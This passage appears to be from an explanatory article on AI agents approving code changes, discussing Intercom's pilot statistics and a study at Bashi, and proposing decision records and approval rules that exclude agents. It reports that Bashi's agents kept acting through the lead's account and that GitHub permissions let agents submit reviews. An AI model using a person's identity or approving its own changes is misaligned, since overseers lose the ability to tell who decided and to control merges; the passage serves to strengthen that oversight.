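Intercom's evidence on safety is weaker. In a pilot of just over 100 AI-approved pull requests, none needed reverting. If 2% of such changes normally need reverting, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no reverts in 100. The company also reports that developers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, but this compares changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them. Agents also drive more than 93% of pull requests, so the few that people still write may be unusually difficult.

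### Recording who decided

Manji proposes giving agents their own GitHub identities, so that the record at least distinguishes them from people. This isn't enough to protect an approval rule, because the GitHub permission that lets an agent open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The rule itself has to exclude agents, which a team can do by listing only people as code owners and requiring a code owner's approval. Agents can still write, comment and merge, but only people should be able to change the repository's protection settings.

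The team should also record who made each decision. A note that an agent writes about its own authority isn't independent evidence, so the person has to confirm the decision through an identity that no agent can use. If Tomas had used a review agent on Mara's 600-line billing change, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Revision | The commit that Mara merged |
| Examined by | Tomas's review agent, with a session number |
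| Findings | Four, of which Tomas confirmed two |
| Tomas's own checks | Both confirmed findings and the billing tests, but not every line |
| Decided by | Tomas, from an account that only he can use |

An analyst with such records wouldn't need to guess whether a person wrote a 700-character review, and wouldn't judge Tomas by his reading speed on lines he never claimed to have read. The team would also have to agree on what an approval means. At Bashi, E1's approvals meant that a person had validated the agents' findings and accepted the change.

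These remedies are mostly untested. Only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist, a requirement that merge tools read the specific test run, was in place during the study. Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still using the lead's account. But Manji cites another project that found the same problem in October 2026 and gave its agent a separate identity.

A decision record also can't prevent rubber-stamping. Tomas could confirm 30 approvals in two minutes, and every record would correctly name him as the decider. The entry for what he checked would be only as reliable as his own account. Manji's checklist therefore recommends occasionally asking reviewers what they read themselves and what they leave to agents and automatic tests. At Bashi, five questions to two engineers revealed a division of labour that the approvals did not record.
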